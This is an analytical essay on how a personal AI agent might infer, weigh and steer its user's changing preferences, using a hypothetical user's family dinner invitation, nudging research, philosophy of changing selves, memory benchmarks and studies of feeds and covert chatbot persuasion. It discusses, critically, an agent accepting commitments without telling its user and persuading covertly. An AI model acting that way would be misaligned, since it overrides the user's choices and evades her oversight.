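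The 1.4-point figure doesn't measure the effect of changing defaults. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) explained that they left out the one trial with default changes, and that government units could rarely change defaults anyway. They mostly measured the effects of reminders, simpler letters, personal wording and comparisons with other people.

A dispute over the average effect of nudging began in 2022, when Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which many psychologists would call small to medium. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and got 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to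 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) challenged the corrections. Of the published effects, 91% are positive. Some of the correction methods assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so they infer that many nudges backfired and were never published. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. When Replication Index analysed only the positive results, it estimated an average effect of 0.37, with a wide margin of error. A planner can't use that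 estimate to predict the effect of a new nudge, because it leaves out the failures.

Combining more studies hasn't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper from October 2026, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to about zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The researchers who did the synthesis warned that such corrections can go too far. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses and also included incentives and training. Its average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction.

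The average effect of nudges matters less to an agent's designer than the enormous variation between them. The largest effect in the 2022 data came from a cafeteria whose customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions, and it is debatable whether that counts as a nudge. A reply that the agent sends unless Dana stops it would probably have a large effect, while a reminder may have very little.

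### Learning from people the default does not move

The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck proposed a way to infer some of what people want from their choices, even when defaults affect those choices. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020) illustrates the method with automatic pension enrolment.

Let a be the share of employees who join when they must sign up, and b the share who join when they must opt out. Suppose the default never drives anyone away from itself, and that the two groups of employees are otherwise alike. With Madrian and Shea's figures, a is 49% and b is 86%. Then 49% of employees would join under either rule, 14% would stay out under either rule, and the other 37% do whatever the default is. Goldin and Reck treat a choice that doesn't change with the default as a real preference. Among employees who choose consistently, the share who want the pension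 is

a / (a + 1 − b) = 0.49 / 0.63 = 78%

The choices of the remaining 37% don't reveal what they want. If all of them wanted the pension, 86% of the workforce would want it, and if none did, 49% would. To narrow that range, Goldin and Reck study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the default. An economist could, for example, match employees who follow the default with consistent choosers of the same age and pay, and assume the two groups want the same thing. That assumption could be wrong, because someone who only slightly wants a pension may be easier to sway than someone who badly needs one.

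Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave that 37% unranked. Goldin and Reck go further by using evidence from other people, which Sunstein's appeal to informed, active choosers also requires. An agent could partly avoid relying on other people by comparing its user's own choices across situations. If she accepts dinners with a certain friend whether or not a "yes" is already in her drafts, the agent can be fairly confident that she wants to go.

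Dana has faced only one default with her brother, so her record doesn't show how her choices differ between defaults. Her agent would have to look at other people who answer an estranged sibling without prompting, and they may have had less reason to hesitate than she does.

### Opportunity, ignorance and secrecy

Sugden wants economists to stop looking for the preference behind a choice. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposed judging an arrangement by what it allows people to get. If one arrangement offers everything another does and something more, it gives a person more opportunity, whether or not her wants are stable or sensible. On this view, it is good for her to be able to have wine on Friday and give it up on Saturday, and economists don't need to decide which day's choice reflects her true preference.

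One reply is that some people want fewer temptations. Thaler and Sunstein imagine diners who would eat a dessert placed in front of them but wouldn't walk to another counter for it. Sugden can accept help that people sign up for, because the offer adds to their options. In a savings plan called Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed in advance to raise their contributions with each pay rise and could leave whenever they liked. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. Dana could similarly ask her agent to nag her whenever she leaves a relative's message unanswered for three days.

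The economist Mario Rizzo and the political economist Glen Whitman raised a different problem in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They argued that to improve someone's choices by her own standards, a planner has to know what she truly wants, how strong her bias is, and what she already does to control it. Suppose Dana mutes her brother because she knows that whenever they talk on the phone, she ends up lending him money. An agent that saw only the muted messages might conclude that she was avoiding him, push her to reply, and undo a precaution that had been working.

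Sunstein acknowledges in his Storrs Lectures that people differ, that official help may reduce learning, and that planners make the same errors as everyone else. He finds these objections plausible but too abstract, because whether they hold depends on the facts of each case. He has a point about retirement plans, where an employer must set some default and can at least rule out the ones with high fees. His argument is less comforting for Dana, because the relevant facts are in her family history.

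Other critics object to influence that people don't notice. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, lists several versions of this worry, including that nudges escape the control of the people they affect and that they bypass reasoning. Dung argues that nudges can still be a threat even if they barely work, because weak nudges bring smaller benefits while some of the objections keep their full force. For instance, if it is wrong to influence Dana secretly, it is also wrong to try and fail.

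Secrecy also seems unnecessary. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports research in which telling people about a nudge did not change how susceptible they were to it, although already wanting the option affected their susceptibility. An agent that moves a message up the list can therefore tell the user why without expecting to lose the benefit. But disclosure doesn't protect people much if they follow the nudge just as often after being told.

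### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein now argues that AI can answer some of the old complaints. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) defines a choice engine as a tool, usually online, that recommends what to choose based on what people tell it about themselves and their preferences. It might ask a car buyer about her habits and values, then show her "Good", "Better" and "Best" options, or a single car labelled "Best For You". It could correct for present bias by counting the fuel she would save over ten years.

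His case depends on how much people differ. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on those who have them, so they may do little for the people they are meant to help except make them feel ashamed. Most people would pay to receive reports on their home energy use, but others would pay not to. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks also have more effect on people without self-control problems, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A policy can therefore improve the average choice and still make people worse off overall. An engine that knew each person could leave alone anyone who didn't need help.

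Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. Some only provide a menu. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure you want to?" prompt or require extra clicks before a worker could pick a retirement plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might forbid that plan altogether, in which case the engine would no longer fit Thaler and Sunstein's definition of libertarian paternalism.

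Sunstein concedes that choice engines carry serious risks. An engine may be biased, including in new ways that nobody anticipates, and it may deceive or manipulate users. Its owners may know too little or act in their own interest, for instance by enrolling workers in expensive plans. Sunstein repeats these concerns in *Liberal AI* (2026) and calls for legal safeguards, but maintains that choice engines could make people freer.

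In *Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to that paper, Brendan McCord argues that a choice engine would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. McCord draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people develop judgement only by making choices. A woman who accepts good recommendations for ten years keeps every legal freedom, but she may lose the ability to tell when a recommendation is bad. McCord's evidence is suggestive at most. High-school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice work and 17% lower on exams without it. But learning a school subject may be different from choosing a car or answering a relative. McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. If the engine classifies a preference for staying at home as a self-control failure, its user may come to see it that way too.

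### What years of personal data change

Personal data weakens the complaint that one policy can't suit everybody. An agent that has kept its user's messages for years can choose reminders that suit her rather than the average person. The data can also reduce the ignorance that worries Rizzo and Whitman, because Dana's messages to friends may explain why she muted her brother. But more data can't reveal a preference where she has never made up her mind.

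Hidden influence is a greater worry with a personal agent than in a cafeteria, where all the customers can see that the fruit comes first and can complain about it together. If Dana's agent times a message for when she usually gives in, only she sees it, and she can't compare it with what other users get. The company behind the agent can also steer users more effectively in its own interest when it knows which arguments work on whom. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, attribute both the benefits and the harms of algorithms for consumers largely to personalisation. They argue that the harms arise where consumers lack information or have biases to exploit.

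An agent with an accurate profile of Dana could use it to spare her pointless reminders or to wear her down. So accuracy can't be the only condition for letting the agent steer her. She also needs to be able to see what it is doing and why.

### Four things the agent could do about the dinner

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to someone but still lets her make it. If Dana's agent accepts the invitation in her name, it has made the choice for her. She can no longer ignore the message or reply in her own words, and she can refuse only by cancelling on her brother, who believes she said yes. By Sugden's standard, she has lost opportunities. By contrast, an employee who leaves a pension scheme disappoints nobody, which is a large part of why automatic enrolment seems harmless.

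In their supplement to *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos define a default as what happens if a person stays passive. They therefore don't count an appointment booked for someone in advance as a default, because she still has to turn up. Dana would also have to turn up to a dinner that an agent had accepted for her, and if she stayed passive, her brother would be left waiting at the table.

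So "steering" covers acts that differ greatly in what happens if Dana does nothing.

| What the agent does | If Dana does nothing | If she doesn't want to go |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her of the invitation | Her brother hears nothing | She ignores the reminder |
| Drafts an acceptance | Her brother hears nothing | She deletes or rewrites the draft |
| Tells her it will accept on Thursday unless she objects | Her brother gets a yes | She objects by Thursday, or cancels on him later |
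| Accepts without telling her | Her brother gets a yes | She cancels on him, once she finds out |

Reminding is the easiest to justify. "Your brother has asked you to dinner on the 14th and would like to know by Friday" gives Dana facts she needs and leaves the default unchanged. The agent can still slant a reminder by arguing only one side. If it adds that she wanted to be closer to her family, it should also mention anything she has said about why she stopped writing.

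A draft steers the user more strongly, because sending a finished "yes" takes less work than writing a "no" herself. The agent could reduce this influence by drafting both answers in the same tone, or by asking which she wants before it drafts anything.

Setting a default with notice, the option that looks most like automatic enrolment, suits Dana badly because it would treat her silence as consent, and her trouble may be that she doesn't answer messages. If she let Thursday pass without replying, her brother would have a promise even though her agent had learned almost nothing about what she wants. The agent could safely use a default for something she can undo without anyone noticing, such as keeping the evening of the 14th free in her calendar. If Dana had set up the Thursday rule for family invitations herself, it would be closer to Save More Tomorrow, because she would have chosen the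 commitment in advance.

Thaler and Sunstein's argument doesn't support acting without telling the user. It depends on people being able to opt out easily, and Dana can't opt out of a reply she doesn't know about. An earlier instruction from her, such as "say yes to any family dinner when I'm free", could permit the agent to accept, but being confident that she would enjoy the evening is not enough.

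## Should the agent serve the user's earlier, present or later self?

Suppose Dana told her agent three years ago to say yes to any family dinner when she was free, and has since stopped answering her brother. An agent with a long memory will often face such cases, because it holds wishes from many different times and has to work out which still apply.

Following the newest wish makes sense when a user has changed address or stopped drinking. But the date of a wish doesn't show how carefully the user considered it. Dana may have spent a long weekend with a friend deciding what she wanted from her family, then typed "can't face him" on a crowded bus last night. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that historical data "defines who the user is", while data from the current task determines how the agent should act now. This division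 leaves out old wishes about how to act now, such as "don't let me cancel on him again".

### Accepting a week ahead, cancelling on the day

People with present bias can reverse a plan without learning anything new. Suppose a visit to her brother costs Dana 6 units of effort and nerves on the day and brings her 8 units of satisfaction the day after. She counts today in full and multiplies everything after today by 0.7. The visit is then worth:

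A week ahead: 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4

On the day: 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4

So she accepts the invitation and then cancels. More generally, she accepts any visit whose benefit exceeds its cost, but goes only if 0.7 times the benefit exceeds the cost. When the cost is 6, she accepts and then cancels every visit with a benefit between 6 and about 8.6, but keeps one with a benefit of 10.

In this model, a helpful agent could also change the outcome by accident. If phoning her brother to cancel would cause Dana 1 unit of embarrassment, cancelling is worth −1 and going is worth −0.4, so she goes. If her agent offers to write the apology, most of the embarrassment disappears and she stays at home.

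The Dana of a week ago wanted the visit and the Dana of tomorrow would be glad of it, but their two-to-one majority doesn't settle the matter, because neither of them has to get through the evening. The 0.7 describes how she chooses, and calling it a bias assumes that she judges the visit better in advance. As Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, some people would trust the choice she makes when the moment comes.

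Dana's calendar may not even show whether she has present bias. Suppose she gives today no extra weight, but wakes up with a migraine that raises the cost of the visit from 6 to 9. She accepted when the visit was worth 2, and she cancels now that it is worth −1. The agent sees one acceptance and one cancellation, just as it would if she had present bias. It could learn a little more if the pattern repeated. Someone who keeps underestimating how hard the visits are should eventually start declining them, while someone with present bias may go on accepting and cancelling for years.

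### The nobleman's wife

Dana's values are the same when she cancels as they were a week earlier. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman whose values do change. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise not to consent even if he asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, she is to treat the man who asks as someone else. By the time he inherits, in middle age, he is no longer a socialist, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

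His wife is a proxy with conflicting instructions from his younger and older selves. She refuses to follow the older man's because she made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. Parfit sympathises with her because of his theory of personal identity. He thinks what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness, meaning links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When someone's character or ideals have changed a great deal, it can make sense for him to say that "an earlier self" did something.

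In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that this reasoning also undermines the young man's position. If the middle-aged man can't release his wife from a promise made to an earlier self, then the young man can't give away what belongs to a later self. The wife has also had twenty years to change, so the woman who promised may be gone too. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and character, which should leave him some right to release her.

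Dana's agent would face a similar puzzle if she had asked it to hold her to her plans for her family. It would have even less standing than the wife, since three years later it would probably run on a different model. But Dana only said what she wanted at the time and never asked the agent to resist her if she changed her mind.

Parfit also used connectedness to challenge the idea that a rational person must care equally about every part of her future. Someone may reasonably care less about herself at eighty, because she will have less in common with that woman. This argument offers more of an excuse to someone who neglects her pension than to Dana when she cancels dinner, because Dana's memories and character won't change so much overnight that tomorrow should count for 30% less.

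### Which selves should count?

One view is that desires stop counting once a person no longer has them. Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he no longer does. His younger self did not mean "if I still want this later", yet it seems odd to say that the earlier desire gives him a reason to write poems now. On this view, Dana's agent should ignore her remark about her family once she has stopped meaning it. But most people think they should take their future desires into account, although they don't have those yet either. Anyone who counts future desires but not past ones needs to explain the difference.

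Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* treats a person as a collective of selves whose different values may all count in a decision. Suppose Dana's values would change if she made up with her brother, and each of her selves rates life with and without the reconciliation out of ten.

| Who is judging | Life with her brother | Life without him |
|---|---|---|
| Dana today | 4 | 6 |
| A later Dana who made up with him | 9 | 2 |
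| A later Dana who did not | 1 | 6 |

The simplest version of this approach scores each option by a weighted average of today's rating and the rating from the later Dana whom that option would produce. With equal weights, life with her brother scores 6.5 and life without him scores 6. If today's Dana has a weight of 0.7, life with him scores 5.5 and life without him still scores 6, so the second option wins. The two options tie when her weight is 0.6. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones. He would also give a past self some weight when the present self is fairly benefiting from her sacrifices. If Dana once turned down a job abroad to keep the family house, and now lives in it, her earlier wishes for the house still carry some weight.

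The philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed a harder case in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). Someone knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to what she should do. On this view, Dana's agent should ignore the 2 and the 1 in her table. If it then compared how each later Dana would feel about the life she actually had, the scores would be 9 and 6, and it would favour the reconciliation.

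These calculations assume that a 9 means the same from each of Dana's selves and that somebody can predict the ratings. A choice can also score higher because it makes her easier to please. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a similar problem with nudges.

A person deciding for herself can choose how much weight to give her earlier, present and later selves by considering which of them she owes something to. If an agent chose the weights for her, it would be deciding how much of her present life she should give up for a later one, and it couldn't find the answer in her messages.

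### Margo's earlier wishes

The best-known dispute about whether an earlier self can overrule a later one concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She read mysteries but skipped around in them at random, painted the same picture repeatedly, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, with a clear mind, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has a treatable infection.

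Dworkin thought doctors should respect the document Margo signed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying painting or a sandwich, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole good. Margo still has pleasures, but she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so Dworkin would follow the judgement she made when she could.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this lets a contented patient die for the sake of convictions she no longer has. She also doubted that people who sign such documents know what dementia would be like for them, and pointed out that many people don't plan their lives as a story that needs the right ending. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position. She argued that many patients lose the ability to plan but can still care about things and think them worthwhile, so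 their present wishes deserve respect even if they need help to act on them.

Dworkin's argument helps an agent less than it may seem to. He gives the earlier Margo authority because the later one can't reconsider. Dana can reconsider, so even on his view she may withdraw what she said three years ago. Dresser's point about ignorance applies to Dana directly, because when she told her agent to accept every family dinner, she didn't know that she and her brother would fall out.

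### Tied to the mast

Some people ask in advance to be overruled. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs to be let go. Philosophers and doctors call such arrangements Ulysses contracts. For example, a person with bipolar disorder may ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time.

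Ulysses has a stronger case than the nobleman, and the differences between them suggest when an earlier instruction may override a present one.

1. **She gave the instruction herself and foresaw this refusal.** Ulysses told his crew what to do when he gave the opposite order. "I want to be closer to my family" doesn't cover the evening when Dana wants to cancel, but "don't let me cancel on him on the day" does. A preference that the agent inferred from her behaviour never meets this condition, because she didn't ask for anything.
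2. **Her present wish comes from a passing state.** The Sirens' song ends. If Dana wants to cancel because she has just learned that her brother took money from their mother, she has a new reason, and the old instruction didn't allow for it.
3. **She still accepts the arrangement when she is calm.** Ulysses is grateful once the ship has passed, whereas the nobleman would revoke his document on any day of the week. This condition also answers Simon Beck's objection, because one self is no longer binding another who disagrees. The same person endorses the rule both before and after the moment when she wants to break it.
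4. **Being held to it costs little and soon ends.** Ulysses loses an hour, and the nobleman loses his estate for good.

Under the present-bias model, such a rule should require Dana to cancel by the evening before. At that point both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the visit is worth 1.4 to her and she would keep it. Making her wait an hour before she cancels wouldn't help, since the visit would still be today and still be worth −0.4 to her.

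Even then, the agent can do little more than decline to write the apology. The nobleman's wife had a legal veto, but Dana can phone her brother and cancel the dinner herself. The agent also often can't tell a passing mood from a real change of mind, since "I don't want to see him" fits both. When it can't tell, it should do as she says now. Mistakenly cancelling a dinner she can rearrange is less serious than having software hold her to a plan she has given up.

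### Can current agents keep track of a changed preference?

To apply any of these conditions, an agent has to know what its user wanted, when she wanted it, and whether she has since withdrawn it. The agent can forget a preference, apply it where it doesn't belong, or miss that she has withdrawn it, and these failures look alike to her. Researchers mostly test for them with simulated users, because nobody keeps a reliable record of when real people's preferences change.

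Remembering a user's preferences is the easiest part of the problem, and AI systems still get it wrong at times. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses histories of ten simulated users whose preferences emerge and become more specific over many conversations. Models that read the whole history chose the right reply from eight options 76% to 88% of the time. Systems that stored the history and searched it, all running on the older GPT-4o mini, did so 66% to 81% of the time. When these systems had to write their own replies, they satisfied the simulated user at the first attempt in about half of the tasks, but in only 20% to 33% of those that combined preferences from several areas of life, such as a trip involving both food and flights.

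A stored preference can have no effect if the agent's memory system fails to retrieve it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how users want an agent to treat them, for instance whether it should check before it acts. They put four simulated users through 99 sessions covering four months. Three memory systems that search for relevant entries supplied the preference that mattered in 7 of 334 sampled decisions. These systems tended to retrieve the subject of earlier tasks but not the user's reactions. A simple text file that the agent read in full supplied the preference in 60 of 111 decisions.

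Agents with the file did worse, though, when users wanted different treatment at work and in private life. They got both right in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for agents with no memory, and often carried a preference from one setting into the other. Someone like Dana might be happy for her agent to answer colleagues on its own but want to see every message to her family before it is sent. An agent that remembers only her preference about colleagues could do more damage than one that remembers neither preference.

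*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolates this kind of error with 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She can afford it in the first situation, but in the second her wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered both situations appropriately in only 4% to 18% of pairs. They did much better when they could choose from four ready-made replies, and the best model got 66% of pairs right. This suggests that models can often recognise when a preference doesn't apply but still follow it when they write the answer themselves. The exact figures deserve some caution because another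 AI model graded the written answers and the researchers left out replies that hedged between two options.

Withdrawals are even harder to handle when the user doesn't announce them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% of the questions right overall. In the simpler cases, where the old and new remarks concerned the same thing, it correctly identified old information as out of date 92% of the time when asked directly. But it objected only 30% of the time when a request took the old information for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan for a bike the user rides every day. If Dana's habits changed and she carelessly told her agent to "do the usual", it would probably follow her old habits.

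*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simulated users whose preferences change after a life event without their saying so. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. The best of 25 models chose the right reply from five options 53% of the time. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. However, they scored only about 3 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. In a smaller test with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

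That result is a reason for the user to tell her agent when she changes her mind, not for the agent to guess more boldly. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate, before and after a planned experience, six preferences it might affect. Only 17.5% of the experiences came with a large shift in at least two of the six, and some of those shifts may have been ordinary variation in survey answers. An agent that assumed a new job or a divorce had changed its user's wishes would therefore often be wrong. It would do better to mark the old preference as doubtful.

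Explicit statements help, but an agent can still act on an outdated preference. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with a written memory scored 80% on tracking changed preferences but used the outdated one in about a quarter of cases. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a small Qwen model answered with an old preference more often when the sentence saying it no longer applied was closer to the question. Its error rate rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o made no such errors.

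Part of the problem is how memories are stored. *DynamicMem* (2026) compared five memory systems over 15 simulated months and found that none both kept facts that stayed true and replaced those that had changed, because whatever protected stable facts tended to block updates. Some systems overwrite old entries. *PACMI* (2026) found that this left them unable to answer questions about the past, and marked old entries as invalid instead.

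If Dana's proxy agent replaces "wants to be closer to her family" with "avoids her brother", it assumes that past desires lapse, and nobody can later ask whether she ever took the earlier one back. If it keeps both entries, dated and in her own words, she can still decide which of them she stands by.

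## Have recommenders and assistants already shaped the preferences an agent learns?

Dana can tell from dated entries when her wishes changed, but not why. She may have learned something about her brother, or she may have got used to an inbox that kept placing his messages near the bottom. In the second case, her agent would be acting on a wish that software helped create.

Researchers have good evidence that recommenders change what people see and do. The evidence that they change what people want is weaker, and most of it concerns entertainment and politics. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how close people want to be to their families.

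### Seeing, doing and wanting

Preference shaping is a lasting change in what someone wants, caused by the system that serves or observes her. Suppose a video site recommends more cookery programmes and a user starts watching more of them. The site has changed what she sees and does, but she may still want what she wanted before, and she might return to her old viewing if the site restored its old recommendations.

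A researcher can show that a system changes what people see by comparing its selection with an alternative. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared 463 users' timelines with what the accounts they followed had posted. Researchers should vary the system at random to show that it also changes what people do, because heavy users of a feed may have differed from other people all along.

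To show that a recommender or assistant has changed what people want, a researcher has to measure the preference separately from the options on the screen and check that the change lasts after the system stops. Time spent on a site is not an adequate measure, because in the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people can stay longer without valuing the site more.

New information can also change a wish without changing what the person cares about. If Dana learns that her brother has stopped drinking, she may want to see him, although she values sobriety and family as much as before. Experiments on political opinion often can't separate a change in values from a change in beliefs, because a reader who comes to favour a tax may have new values or just a new belief about who pays it.

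### A rating beside the film

The laboratory evidence began in 2003 with *Is seeing believing?* by Cosley and colleagues, in which people re-rated films. They mostly repeated their old score when the screen showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below that score, their new scores tended to move in that direction. Because they were rating the films from memory, the number may have affected only what they remembered.

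Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ruled out that possibility. In two of their three laboratory experiments, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and in the third they rated jokes. Viewers gave higher ratings when they were shown higher ratings, and the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the displayed rating. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so viewers weren't just echoing the last number shown. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same group found that showing the prediction as a graphic weakened the effect but never eliminated it.

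These experiments measured what people reported within minutes. They don't show that anyone would have picked a different programme a month later. But a system that learns from ratings can go wrong even if only the reports change. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, the system predicts four, and she gives it three and a half. The system now appears to be wrong by half a star when it was wrong by a whole one, and her rating supports a similar prediction next time.

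A personal agent can create the same problem by asking a leading question. When an invitation arrives, the agent might write to the user, "You usually prefer quiet evenings. Shall I decline?" If she agrees, it may record her answer as confirmation that she likes quiet evenings. To find out what she thinks, it should ask about the invitation before mentioning its guess.

### Switching a feed on and off

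The largest field experiments have tested social media feeds. For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). More than 20,000 people on each platform took part in the experiment.

Guess and colleagues found that the change had large effects on what people saw and did. People without the algorithm spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments with Meta showed people less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media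 polarizes us overblown?* reports that those changes didn't move attitudes either.

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, on a site built to resemble YouTube. They made some people's recommendations lean towards one side of a policy debate, and this had little effect on those people's views on the policy. The exposure was short, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of following such recommendations for years.

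An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching off an algorithm may reveal so little. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, X's default. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives both in standard deviations.

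| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. They were small but visible in the raw answers. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 20% of those who stayed on it called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed.

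Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts. Seven weeks after switching to it, 11.7% of users followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't switched. The chronological feeds of those who had switched also contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. So a user who turned the algorithm off would still see posts from accounts she had found through it.

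Whether recommenders have already shaped a user's preferences matters for any agent that learns from her accounts. For example, she may actively choose to follow an activist, but the entry "follows this activist" doesn't show that a feed had already shown her the activist forty times.

The experiment still doesn't show that X changed what people want. Its questions about policy priorities come closest to measuring that, because they concern what matters to people, whereas views about an investigation may depend on facts the feed supplied. People who switched the algorithm on were still using it when they answered the final survey, so nobody knows whether their new opinions would have lasted without it. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than people who never changed the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits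 didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality could still contribute to it.

### What a short trial can miss

Short experiments are bad at detecting slow change. In the X experiment, switching off the algorithm had an estimated effect of 0.017 standard deviations on all political attitudes combined, too small to distinguish from zero. If a feed moved people by 0.02 standard deviations every seven weeks and the effect kept adding up, the total after five years would be about 0.74, a large change. A seven-week trial of this size would probably not detect the 0.02 shift.

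The data contain no evidence that effects add up so neatly. People might shift a little in the first month and then stop, or drift back when the news changes. The calculation shows only that a null result over seven weeks is compatible with very different outcomes over five years.

The comparison group was also flawed, because most people who switched to a chronological feed in 2020 had already used an algorithmic one for years, and their friends were still using one. The experiment therefore compared people with long exposure to people with slightly less. A better test would follow newcomers for several years and keep some off the algorithm from their first day, which would be hard without a platform's help.

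Still, the null results count against the strong claim that feeds transform their users within weeks, because three months without the algorithm made little difference to what people believed.

### When the assistant does the talking

An assistant can influence its user through conversation as well as selection, and the best evidence so far is that open argument works much better than covert argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1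 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Part of that difference might fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, which is still four times the effect of the covert campaign.

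The result is reassuring about a chatbot that slips in an occasional remark, but less so about a proxy agent. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue. Dana's agent handles her family's messages every week and decides which ones she sees first. Nobody has tested how eight weeks with an agent like hers would affect a person's preferences.

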